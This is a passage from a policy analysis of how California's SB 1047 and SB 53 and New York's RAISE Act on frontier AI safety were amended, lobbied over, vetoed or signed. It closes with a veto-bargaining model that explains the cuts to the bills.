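OpenAI opposed the same text on the same day, telling Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security and because states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts (OpenAI, 2024). It saw a role for states in narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. This was nearly true, though OpenAI did object to giving the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models responsibilities over weapons risks. It proposed no changes to the wording. Amending the bill could not have won OpenAI over, because OpenAI objected to California passing such a law at all.

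### Who stayed opposed

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19 that the amendments had greatly improved the bill but that the Assembly should still reject it. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said the standards and tests that the bill relied on were underdeveloped. To prevent biological and chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They also feared that a law covering only a few large firms would let those firms shape the rules to protect their position. But they supported SB 1047's provisions for CalCompute and whistleblower protection and its new requirement to publish reports. SB 53 ended up consisting largely of those three things, although there is no evidence that Wiener took the list from their letter.

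The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on August 22 in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the bill premature and a duplicate of federal efforts. CalChamber (2024) repeated its opposition the next day. Eight groups, including the Bay Area Council, R Street Institute and TechFreedom, signed a letter urging a veto, which Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but said this could not fix the main problem, which was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, followed on August 30.

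By then the legislature had passed the bill. The legislative history shows 48 votes in favour in the Assembly on August 28, but news reports, including Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, give the vote as 41–9. The lower figure is probably an early count, since Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call if this does not change the result.

On September 6, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organizations, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, formally asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They reminded him that he had warned at a Berkeley event that year against over-regulating AI and chasing "a shiny object". Parts of their letter misdescribed the amended bill. They claimed that developers would be "automatically liable" for whatever others built from their models, but the final text required the original model to have caused or materially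 enabled the harm. They also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some possibility of misuse remained. It clearly could, because reasonable care has never required eliminating all risk.

The table compares the main objections with what Wiener changed in August.

| Objection | Raised by | August change | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers would certify risks under penalty of perjury | Andreessen Horowitz | Clause removed | CalChamber called this a change at the edges |
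| The state could fine companies before any harm | Anthropic | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic welcomed it but disliked the remaining power to seek injunctions |
| The bill covered small companies that fine-tune models | Andreessen Horowitz | $10 million minimum | CalChamber still feared for companies that build on large models |
| A new agency might write rigid rules | Anthropic | Agency abolished, some powers moved | Anthropic found the new arrangement ambiguous |
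| The state should regulate uses, not development | NetChoice, CalChamber | None | Both asked for a veto |
| Congress should act instead | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo | None | All still opposed |

Anthropic, which had objected to particular clauses, became cautiously favourable. The groups in the last two rows rejected the whole approach, so Wiener could have satisfied them only by abandoning it.

### Newsom's veto message

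Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made two main criticisms of the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant evidence of how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

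The first criticism has some merit. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it was. Newsom also called for rules that could keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention that the bill would have let a state agency update the computing threshold. The agency could not have replaced the threshold with a test of what a model can do, so the bill addressed only part of his concern.

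The second criticism applies less well to catastrophic risks. Where a system operates matters a great deal if the worry is that a hospital or bank will make bad decisions with it. But someone who wants help making a pathogen would probably ask a general-purpose chatbot, which people may use mostly for basic functions such as drafting emails. The developer cannot know at release which conversations will be dangerous.

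Addressing the two criticisms would also require different changes to a bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a bill should cover more companies, including some of the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect, but if it is wrong to burden ordinary uses, the bill should cover less. A bill could in theory address both criticisms by applying to models of any size that show a dangerous ability in testing, but that would require reliable tests, which Lofgren and Eshoo said did not yet exist.

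Opponents had made both criticisms in their letters. CalChamber had complained that the bill equated size with risk and regulated the technology instead of its uses, and NetChoice's group had also made the second point. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence resembles Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that the bill had no "evidentiary basis". After the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data. The similarity shows that Newsom agreed with the opponents on these points, but it is weak evidence that he took the arguments from their letters, since they were widely available by then.

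Newsom did not discuss liability, open-source models, cloud customer checks or kill switches, which took up large parts of CalChamber's letter. He also rejected OpenAI's argument. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence. CalChamber had called the threats "in no way" imminent, but Newsom said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

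The message therefore doesn't show which provisions he rejected. The only one he named was the Board of Frontier Models, and he described its role without criticizing it. He did not mention the release ban, the shutdown duty, outside audits or the size of the fines. He even wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which would support binding provisions. That doesn't mean he accepted every clause he didn't criticize, because a governor can reject a whole bill without going through it clause by clause. His office was no more specific in its announcement, which Crouse (2024) quotes in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. It said the bill fell short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution".

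Transformer attributes Newsom's veto to pressure from industry. That pressure was certainly heavy, with 165 companies and organizations registering opposition to SB 1047, according to the local news outlet San Francisco Public Press. But Newsom may also have believed his stated reasons, and the letters cannot show how much weight he gave to either.

Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to a copy of a Verge article on The Verge Today.

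### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a political scientist and former judge; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. They published their final report on June 17, 2025.

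The governor's experts endorsed no particular bill, but they described their approach as "trust, but verify", a phrase that both SB 53's supporters and Anthropic later used. They recommended more openness about risks, incident reporting, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Transformer noticed that their report contained no serious discussion of legal liability. This made liability hard to revive in 2025, because Wiener could credit the governor's own experts with the idea of a disclosure rule but not a liability rule.

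Opponents also quoted the report. CalChamber and two other trade associations cited it against SB 53's revenue threshold, because the experts had called thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics undesirable, giving the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. The associations also cited the experts' warning that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities with care. After Newsom commissioned the report, both sides argued over whether SB 53 followed it and gave less attention to whether to regulate frontier models at all.

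### SB 53 from February to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with whistleblower protection and a new plan for CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that had attracted the least opposition. The Senate passed the bill 37–0. That vote is weak evidence of support for regulating safety, because Wiener added the main publishing and reporting duties later, while the bill was in the Assembly. When the bill returned to the Senate in September with those duties, eight senators voted against it.

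The first big expansion, on July 8, three weeks after the working group reported, required developers to publish safety protocols and a transparency report for each new model, and to report incidents to the attorney general. On July 16 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added capability thresholds, audits and an annual revenue threshold of $100 million. Until then the bill had covered any company that passed the computing threshold, and committee staff said the revenue threshold would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

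The committee also added a weaker version of SB 1047's shutdown duty. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident, but they would not have needed that ability. The July text also came close to the release ban. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing the model anyway and explain how it made that decision. This did not forbid release, but a company would have found such an explanation embarrassing to publish. Neither disclosure is among the requirements that committee staff listed in September.

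The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which of hundreds of bills go forward. San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 left the committee on August 29 with a weakening amendment and that a much larger rewrite followed on September 5. The table compares the working group's recommendations, as committee staff described them, with the July bill (including the committee's amendments) and the September bill.

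| Working group's advice | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies' risk assessments and safeguards visible | Publish results of assessments, including those of internal use | Publish summaries; internal-use assessments go to the state as confidential summaries |
| Combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Includes any theft of model weights | Includes theft only if it causes death or injury |
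| Use outside evaluators | Annual audits from 2030 | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Consider protecting people who report risks that break no law | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety roles |
| Avoid thresholds based on a company's general characteristics | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Be able to update thresholds | Attorney general may do so by rule | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

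The higher revenue threshold mattered most to mid-sized companies. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had all the duties in the July bill but only the lighter ones in the September text. Newsom's veto message and the working group's report had both warned that smaller companies or models could be dangerous. San Francisco Public Press named only five companies it thought the final bill covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

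Wiener also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty is for breaking the bill's rules, not for deaths in a disaster, so San Francisco Public Press misread the bill when it worked out the penalty as $20,000 for each of 50 lives lost.

One September change widened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, as in the July version, to more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had questioned the higher number at a hearing. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said, "We had to pick a number."

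The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing to opposition. Mebust told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". Mebust's account is good evidence that Newsom's staff took part before the legislature voted, but it doesn't connect them to any particular cut.

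### Positions before SB 53 was signed

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced by the privacy committee, the company described the bill's requirements as practices that it and several competitors already followed, and warned that without a law, companies with more powerful models might be tempted to scale back their safety and disclosure work to compete. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic and would bind any competitor that wanted to do less.

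In an August 11 letter, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they joined a parallel arrangement such as the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US agency. The September bill did part of this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal laws or guidance for incident reporting if they were at least as strict, but it did not include the European code or voluntary agreements. OpenAI's letter came early enough to have prompted the clause, but the working group and trade associations had also been discussing common standards.

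Google took no public position. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and they wanted the bill to make clear that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially changed. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. The signed law kept its test based on developer revenue. Even so, the associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", in a much milder tone than CalChamber had used when requesting a veto a year earlier. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Alliance remained opposed, though committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

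The University of California supported the bill, as did unions including the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a district council of iron workers. After the vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *What They Are Saying*, a release with statements from academics such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. In the same release, Wiener's office assured readers that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI, although he had spent much of 2024 defending such liability.

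### Lobbying money

Opponents' spending on these bills is harder to determine than their public positions. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their total lobbying payments each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but not to divide the total among them. If a company reports $200,000 for a quarter and lists SB 53 with 19 other bills, it may have spent nearly all of the money on SB 53 or almost none. The total is only an upper limit on what the company paid its own lobbyists to work on the bill that quarter.

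Lobbying totals don't capture all of a company's influence on a bill. A company can pay dues to a trade association that lobbies for it, and the association's report does not show which members wanted a clause removed. The totals also exclude opinion articles, podcasts and campaign donations. Transformer reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year, and that two new political groups formed in August 2025 to oppose AI regulation. One was Meta's, and the other, Leading the Future, had backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Such groups spend money on elections, so a legislator may fear their spending next year even though it won't appear as lobbying on this year's bill.

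Even an exact figure for each bill would show how hard a company tried and not whether it succeeded.

### The signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 57–7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. Unlike SB 1047's Assembly vote, both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, had told Transformer he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign by the end of the month.

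Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In his signing statement, he presented the law as a way to protect Californians while pressing the federal government to adopt national standards. He signed it even though both criticisms in his 2024 veto message for SB 1047 also applied to it. Its main duties cover only companies with very large models and very large revenues, and they apply whether or not customers use a model in high-risk settings.

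## Getting a frontier AI bill signed in New York

Governor Newsom's staff helped negotiate SB 53 before California's legislature voted on it. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul did not send the sponsors her own version until December. By then the bill's opponents had been lobbying her for six months, and for the last two they could cite a finished California law.

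### The June 2025 votes

The Senate passed print B on June 12 by 58 votes to 1, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025). Senator Jeremy Cooney cast the only vote against and gave no reason on the floor. The Rules Committee had approved the bill 20–0 earlier that day, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, which also lists two Republicans, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, among the cosponsors. PRIA's headline total of 78–1 combines the committee and Senate votes. The Assembly passed the bill the same day by a reported 119 votes to 22, but PRIA gives no Assembly count, so that figure still needs checking against the Assembly's roll call.

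The Senate vote is weak evidence of support for any particular clause, because no senator debated the bill. Gounardes, the only senator who spoke on it, described it as a requirement that companies write safety plans and did not mention the release ban or the changes made three days earlier. He said the head of Anthropic wanted a "pull-the-plug contingency plan" from government and told colleagues "that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today", although no version of the bill required such a plan.

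The transcript also suggests why the sponsors made their last cuts on June 9. A New York bill must wait three days in its final form before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. Later that session, senators argued over whether an unrelated energy bill had met the midnight deadline on June 9, the date of print B. Bores and Gounardes could not have kept bargaining over the outside audit after that night and still had a vote on June 12 without a waiver.

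Bores told MultiState that the whistleblower section was cut in June because his office believed New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it. This is good evidence that redundancy was the reason, since it is the sponsor's own account from the time, although he may also have been glad to shorten the bill if he was short of time. Nobody has given a similar explanation for dropping the audit, and no source shows that either cut won a particular legislator's vote.

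Bores had looked for objections much earlier. He gave the leading AI companies a first draft in about autumn 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025). Some companies sent detailed comments. Others, he said, sent none and then spent heavily to kill the bill. He singled out Californian venture capital firms.

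### Six months of lobbying

Hochul had kept a contentious bill waiting before. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes that lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and that Hochul asked for the bill on December 22 and vetoed it. The RAISE Act reached her desk on December 9, 180 days after it passed. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, cites unnamed sources who suggested that she let it linger to extract as much as possible from both sides. The earlier delay makes this one look fairly ordinary, so the wait alone doesn't support their suggestion.

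Opponents asked Hochul for different things. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto, and Chamber of Progress told her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". Some companies instead asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports the lobbyists' argument that companies needed uniform rules from state to state. According to Dayen, a representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, told The New York Times that it wanted the same. After Newsom signed SB 53, a veto became less likely and less necessary. Insiders told Transformer in October that they expected Hochul to weaken the bill rather than kill it.

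The best-documented spending is that of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer went through state disclosures and advertising records and found:

- contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms to work in Albany and across the state in 2025, including one for "hyperlocal activation services" such as recruiting local advocates and organizing petitions
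- almost $60,000 of Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June, at about one cent each
- between $57,000 and almost $70,000 of Facebook advertisements, which appeared about 2 million times between the start of June and early August, some with a form letter to the governor attached

These sums come to more than $360,000 for one group, but only the Google figure is for the RAISE Act alone. The contracts and the Facebook advertisements also concerned other AI bills. The sponsors' press release on the New York State Senate's site says that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the act. That may be true of all companies' lobbying combined, but the records Transformer found are not enough to tell.

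Supporters lobbied too. Transformer reported that labour groups, start-ups, investors and experts including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. It also cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it, but did not name the pollster. In December, volunteers urged one another to phone the governor's office. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025), a post for these volunteers, noted that a prediction market gave the bill an 80% chance of becoming law, but that this included the chance of a badly weakened version becoming law. The writer declined to guess how likely that was.

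### Money around the governor and the sponsor

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's campaign. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, held a fundraiser for her, and so did Tech:NYC, according to Dayen. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky, a freelance journalist who wrote about the negotiations for Transformer. Conway's event is therefore weak evidence of influence without an explanation of why Bores's was less effective.

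By then Bores was running for Jerry Nadler's congressional seat in Manhattan. In the week of December 8, the super PAC Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helps fund, began advertising against him through its affiliate Think Big. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) The advertisement attacked the RAISE Act by name and said it would "crush innovation". Dayen reports that the wider group had pledged $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections and that Conway was backing it.

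The primary was still many months away, and Lapowsky suggested that the group may have been trying to influence Hochul's decision as well as Bores's voters. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the governor's proposal but was guessing at her motives, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that campaign donations have "no impact on government decisions". The timing fits the source's guess, but the advertisers and the governor may simply have been working to the same end-of-year deadline.

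### The December counter-proposal

On December 9, the day the legislature delivered the bill, Hochul returned a marked-up copy to the sponsors. Lapowsky, and then Axios and Dayen, reported that she had crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with SB 53's text, almost word for word. All three relied on unnamed people who had seen the document. Devoe would not discuss the details but did not deny them.

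The three reporters may have relied on the same few sources, but later evidence supports their accounts. After the signing, City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described the governor's opening position the same way, and the final law closely follows SB 53. The contents of her proposal are therefore well established, but there is much less evidence about her reasons for making it or what the two sides said in private.

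Sources disagreed about how far Hochul had gone to meet industry's wishes. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during earlier talks, and that Hochul ignored those preferences in her proposal. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources' account does not quite contradict what the group's representative told The New York Times, because a group can want a bill to look more like SB 53 without wanting SB 53 itself. If Lapowsky's sources were right, the governor offered the industry more than its main local trade group had asked for.

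One source also saw little difference between signing the proposal and vetoing the bill. The large developers it covered already had to follow the same rules in California, so the main change would have been that New York's attorney general could punish violations. The proposal also dropped the RAISE Act's coverage of models distilled from frontier models, a provision written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind.

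Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on the bill, so her deadline was December 20. (Dayen puts the end of the talks at December 19 and the last day to sign at December 31.) One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." City & State also reports a stalemate at first, with Hochul treating her proposal as her best offer.

### What the sponsors won back

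The talks produced a deal within ten days. The table compares the legislature's bill, the governor's opening proposal as the press described it, and the terms that became law.

| | Print B, June | Governor's proposal, December 9 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if someone faces imminent death | 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
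| Is a suspected incident enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is increased risk without harm enough? | Yes | No | Only if a model deceives its developer |
| Safety plan | Must describe "reasonable protections" | Says how the company "approaches" risks | Says "in detail" how the company "handles" risks |
| New state office | None | None reported | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
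| Test for the heavier duties | Over $100 million of training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |

The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline, which is one-fifth of California's 15 days, and the duty to report an incident that a company reasonably believes has happened. Berman and Oberfield describe "strong efforts" to get the 15-day limit into the final text, so industry lost something it wanted. But industry won the narrower definition of an incident, so the short deadline applies to fewer events.

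The sponsors won back a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

The new office was a gain over both earlier texts. Neither of the agencies that print B named to receive safety plans would have had staff dedicated to the subject. Gounardes told City & State that the office's powers went further than California's, and its power to write rules supports his claim. The changes to the safety plans are much smaller, consisting of one different verb and the phrase "in detail". Companies also no longer have to publish their plans before they release a model, a loss that IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports but the sponsors' press release does not mention.

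None of the published accounts explains why Hochul changed her position after presenting her text as final. In his statement on the day of the signing, Bores said only that he, Gounardes and the governor had negotiated that week. The sponsors' resistance may have been enough, since a governor who says she wants to lead on AI safety would not have wanted to explain a veto.

### Hochul's approval memo

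Hochul signed the bill on December 19 and gave her reasons in an accompanying memo. Besides the complaint about vagueness, the memo describes her agreement with the legislature as "certain clarifications", though that agreement repealed every section of the act.

In the long passage that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, the memo says the agreement would add requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Print B already had both requirements. The agreement did add "standardized criteria" for the frameworks, meaning SB 53's list of topics, which is more specific than the legislature's general duty to describe reasonable protections. The passage does not mention the release ban.

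Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society shared industry's concern about vagueness. He told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable", though he added that many laws have this problem.

The memo also differs from the law on when the reporting period starts. The memo gives a company 72 hours from when it has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, so a company could delay a report by delaying that decision. According to the sponsors' press release, issued the same day, companies must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has happened. The final text uses the sponsors' standard. Either the memo was loosely worded or the two sides still understood the deal differently when Hochul signed. Negotiators in a similar position should insist on agreed statutory language before the signature.

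One sentence in the memo favours developers. If an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer may describe the limits of what it knows in its incident report. The sentence concerns what a report may contain and does not excuse a developer from filing one, so Berman and Oberfield go a bit too far in reading it as softening liability.

### President Trump's executive order

On December 11, two days after Hochul sent her proposal and eight days before she signed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likely challenges include claims that a state is interfering with interstate commerce or forcing companies to speak against their will, and the federal government could also withhold funds.

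The counter-proposal came before the order, but the expectation of an order might have prompted it. Trump had announced that week that he would sign one, after an attempt to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill failed. Some people were already suggesting SB 53 as a model for a national standard, and a governor who expected a legal fight could have seen an advantage in a law that matched California's.

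No participant has publicly said that the December 11 federal order frightened Hochul. Her statements treat federal inaction as a reason to regulate. In her press release, quoted by Axios, she said that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while Washington lagged behind. On the day of the signing, Bores mentioned the order only to claim that he and his allies had defeated it. Berman and Oberfield call the signature an apparent act of defiance. The bill's terms also became stricter after December 11, and one would expect the opposite if the order had frightened her.

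Matching SB 53 weakened the complaint that companies face a patchwork of different state rules, but it did not protect New York from the argument that the law compels speech. That argument applies to duties to publish, which are most of what the deal kept. The release ban, which the deal removed, regulated what companies did and would have been harder to attack as compelled speech.

### From signature to final text

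On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." For the next three months, though, the enacted law was still print B, so lawyers gave their clients different start dates. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the act would be enforceable 90 days after signing, which was true of print B, while Davis Wright Tremaine expected January 1, 2027, the date in the agreed replacement. Morrison Foerster warned in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

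The chapter amendment that made the revisions reached the legislature in early January. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates its introduction to January 6, two days before the Senate's S 8828 was introduced, so it probably means the Assembly's companion bill, A 9449. Both houses had passed the amendment by March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) quotes her as saying that it set "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety". As far as public accounts of the December agreement show, none of the terms in the table changed between then and the final text.

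Bores and Gounardes had already praised the act publicly in December. Gounardes called it "an enormous win" in the press release and told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". That claim is fair for reporting deadlines, penalties for repeat violations and the regulator's powers, but wrong for whistleblower protection.

Bores was more careful, saying the deal had moved New York beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "merely a first step". Some in industry had wanted that law to be the most any state would require. Neither sponsor publicly criticized Hochul for the clauses they had lost. Gounardes's later bills, such as the one on third-party verification, are better evidence of what he thought was missing.

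## Judging whether the cuts were the price of enactment

Calling a cut the price of enactment means claiming that the bill would have failed if its sponsors had kept the clause and changed nothing else. This claim is easy to confuse with two weaker ones, that the cut made enactment more likely and that it was worth making.

Suppose a governor has a 60% chance of signing a bill with outside audits and a 75% chance of signing it without them. Dropping the audits makes enactment more likely, but it isn't necessary, because the bill would probably become law with them. Whether the sponsor should drop them depends on how much they matter. If the law is worth 100 with audits and 90 without, the sponsor should drop them, because that raises the bill's expected value from 60 to 67.5. If the law is worth only 70 without audits, the sponsor should keep them, because dropping them lowers the expected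 value from 60 to 52.5.

A sponsor can defend a cut by showing that it was worth making given the odds at the time. But a drafter in another state needs to know whether including the clause would stop a bill from becoming law, and a sponsor's reasonable guess in 2025 doesn't establish that.

### A simple model of veto bargaining

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) explains political scientists' standard model of this kind of bargaining, using Congress and the president. For state bills, the players are a legislature and a governor. Each has a favourite policy on a line and prefers policies closer to it. The legislature proposes a bill, and if the governor vetoes it, the status quo remains. The governor therefore signs any bill that is at least as close to the governor's favourite as the status quo is. If the status quo is q and the governor's favourite is a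 higher number p, the governor will sign anything from q to 2p − q. The legislature picks the bill it likes best in that range.

The table puts the bills on such a line, with 0 for no law and 100 for SB 1047. The points for each provision are only illustrative.

| Text | Points for each provision | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | Publishing and reporting 20, release ban 25, safety duty with large fines 20, audits 15, shutdown 10, cloud checks 10 | 100 |
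| RAISE Act, print B | Publishing and reporting 20, release ban 25, safety duty with large fines 20 | 65 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Publishing and reporting 20, audits 15 | 35 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publishing and reporting 20, audits 15 | 35 |
| Amended RAISE Act | Publishing and reporting 20, new office and faster incident reports 5 | 25 |
| SB 53, signed | Publishing and reporting 20 | 20 |

With no law in force, a governor whose ideal is 25 will sign anything up to 50. A legislature that wants 100 and knows this will offer 50, and the governor will sign it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes does not show how much power the veto gives. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron calls the effect on bills that are never vetoed a "silent tempering". The RAISE Act's sponsors may have dropped the audit in June 2025 because they expected Governor Hochul to object, even if nobody in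 her office had asked them to.

Vetoes happen when the legislature misjudges the governor. In one of Cameron and McCarty's worked examples, rescaled to this line, the governor is either strict, with a favourite of 25, or lenient, with a favourite of 60. A strict governor would sign any bill up to 50, while a lenient one would sign even a bill at 100. The legislature can offer 50 and be sure of a law, or offer 100 and risk getting nothing. It should offer 100 if it thinks the governor is more likely to be lenient than strict. Wiener was in roughly this position in August 2024, when Governor Newsom had not yet set out his objections to SB 1047.

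### What a veto reveals

A veto of the whole bill shows at most that the total was too high. A strict governor who vetoed SB 1047 at 100 would have signed a bill with only the release ban and the publishing duties (45), or one with only the safety duty, the cloud checks and the publishing duties (50). Some large cut was therefore necessary for the bill to become law, but no particular clause had to be cut. The veto alone doesn't show which clause Newsom disliked most.

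A governor may also veto a bill he prefers to no law. A lenient governor who signs at 100 ends up 40 points from his preferred 60. If he vetoes and the sponsor returns with a bill at 50, he is only 10 points away. If no second bill comes, the result is 0, which is 60 points away. In this example, he does better by signing only if the chance of no second bill is above 60%.

That chance probably looked much smaller in September 2024. Newsom announced his expert group on the day of the veto, and Wiener could introduce another bill within months. The veto therefore doesn't prove that Newsom would rather have had no law than SB 1047. He said in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, which is consistent with vetoing the bill to get a milder one. The message is also consistent with a sincere objection, and there is no evidence that he vetoed the bill for that reason.

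The model also treats a bill as a single quantity of regulation. Newsom objected partly that SB 1047 covered the wrong AI models, and a sponsor could not have met that objection just by deleting duties.

### How a chapter amendment helps the governor

In California, the governor decides on the legislature's final text, while New York's governor can respond with text of her own. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* describes this as a third option between signing and vetoing that can change a bill's basic intent.

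On the illustrative line, suppose the legislature most prefers print B, at 65, the governor most prefers 25, and no other law exists. Under California's procedure, the legislature offers 50 and the governor accepts. Under New York's, the governor can offer 25, and the legislature accepts because it prefers that to no law. The difference in procedure alone moves the law from 50 to 25.

By December 2025, however, California had enacted SB 53, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2026 and would cover the large developers that New York wanted to regulate. After a veto of the RAISE Act, those companies would therefore soon have been at about 20 instead of 0. A governor with a favourite of 25 would then sign no bill above 30, so print B was even further out of reach than before Newsom signed SB 53. The sponsors also had less to lose by refusing Hochul's opening proposal. It nearly copied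 SB 53, according to Axios, so it would have given them little that California had not already enacted. That may be part of the reason she improved her offer within ten days, although nobody involved has publicly said so.

Governor Hochul could credibly threaten a veto. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counts 140 vetoes among 856 bills that year, and another 88 bills that she signed after negotiating amendments. About 60 of the vetoed bills had passed unanimously, so the Senate's 58–1 vote for the RAISE Act did little to protect it from a veto.

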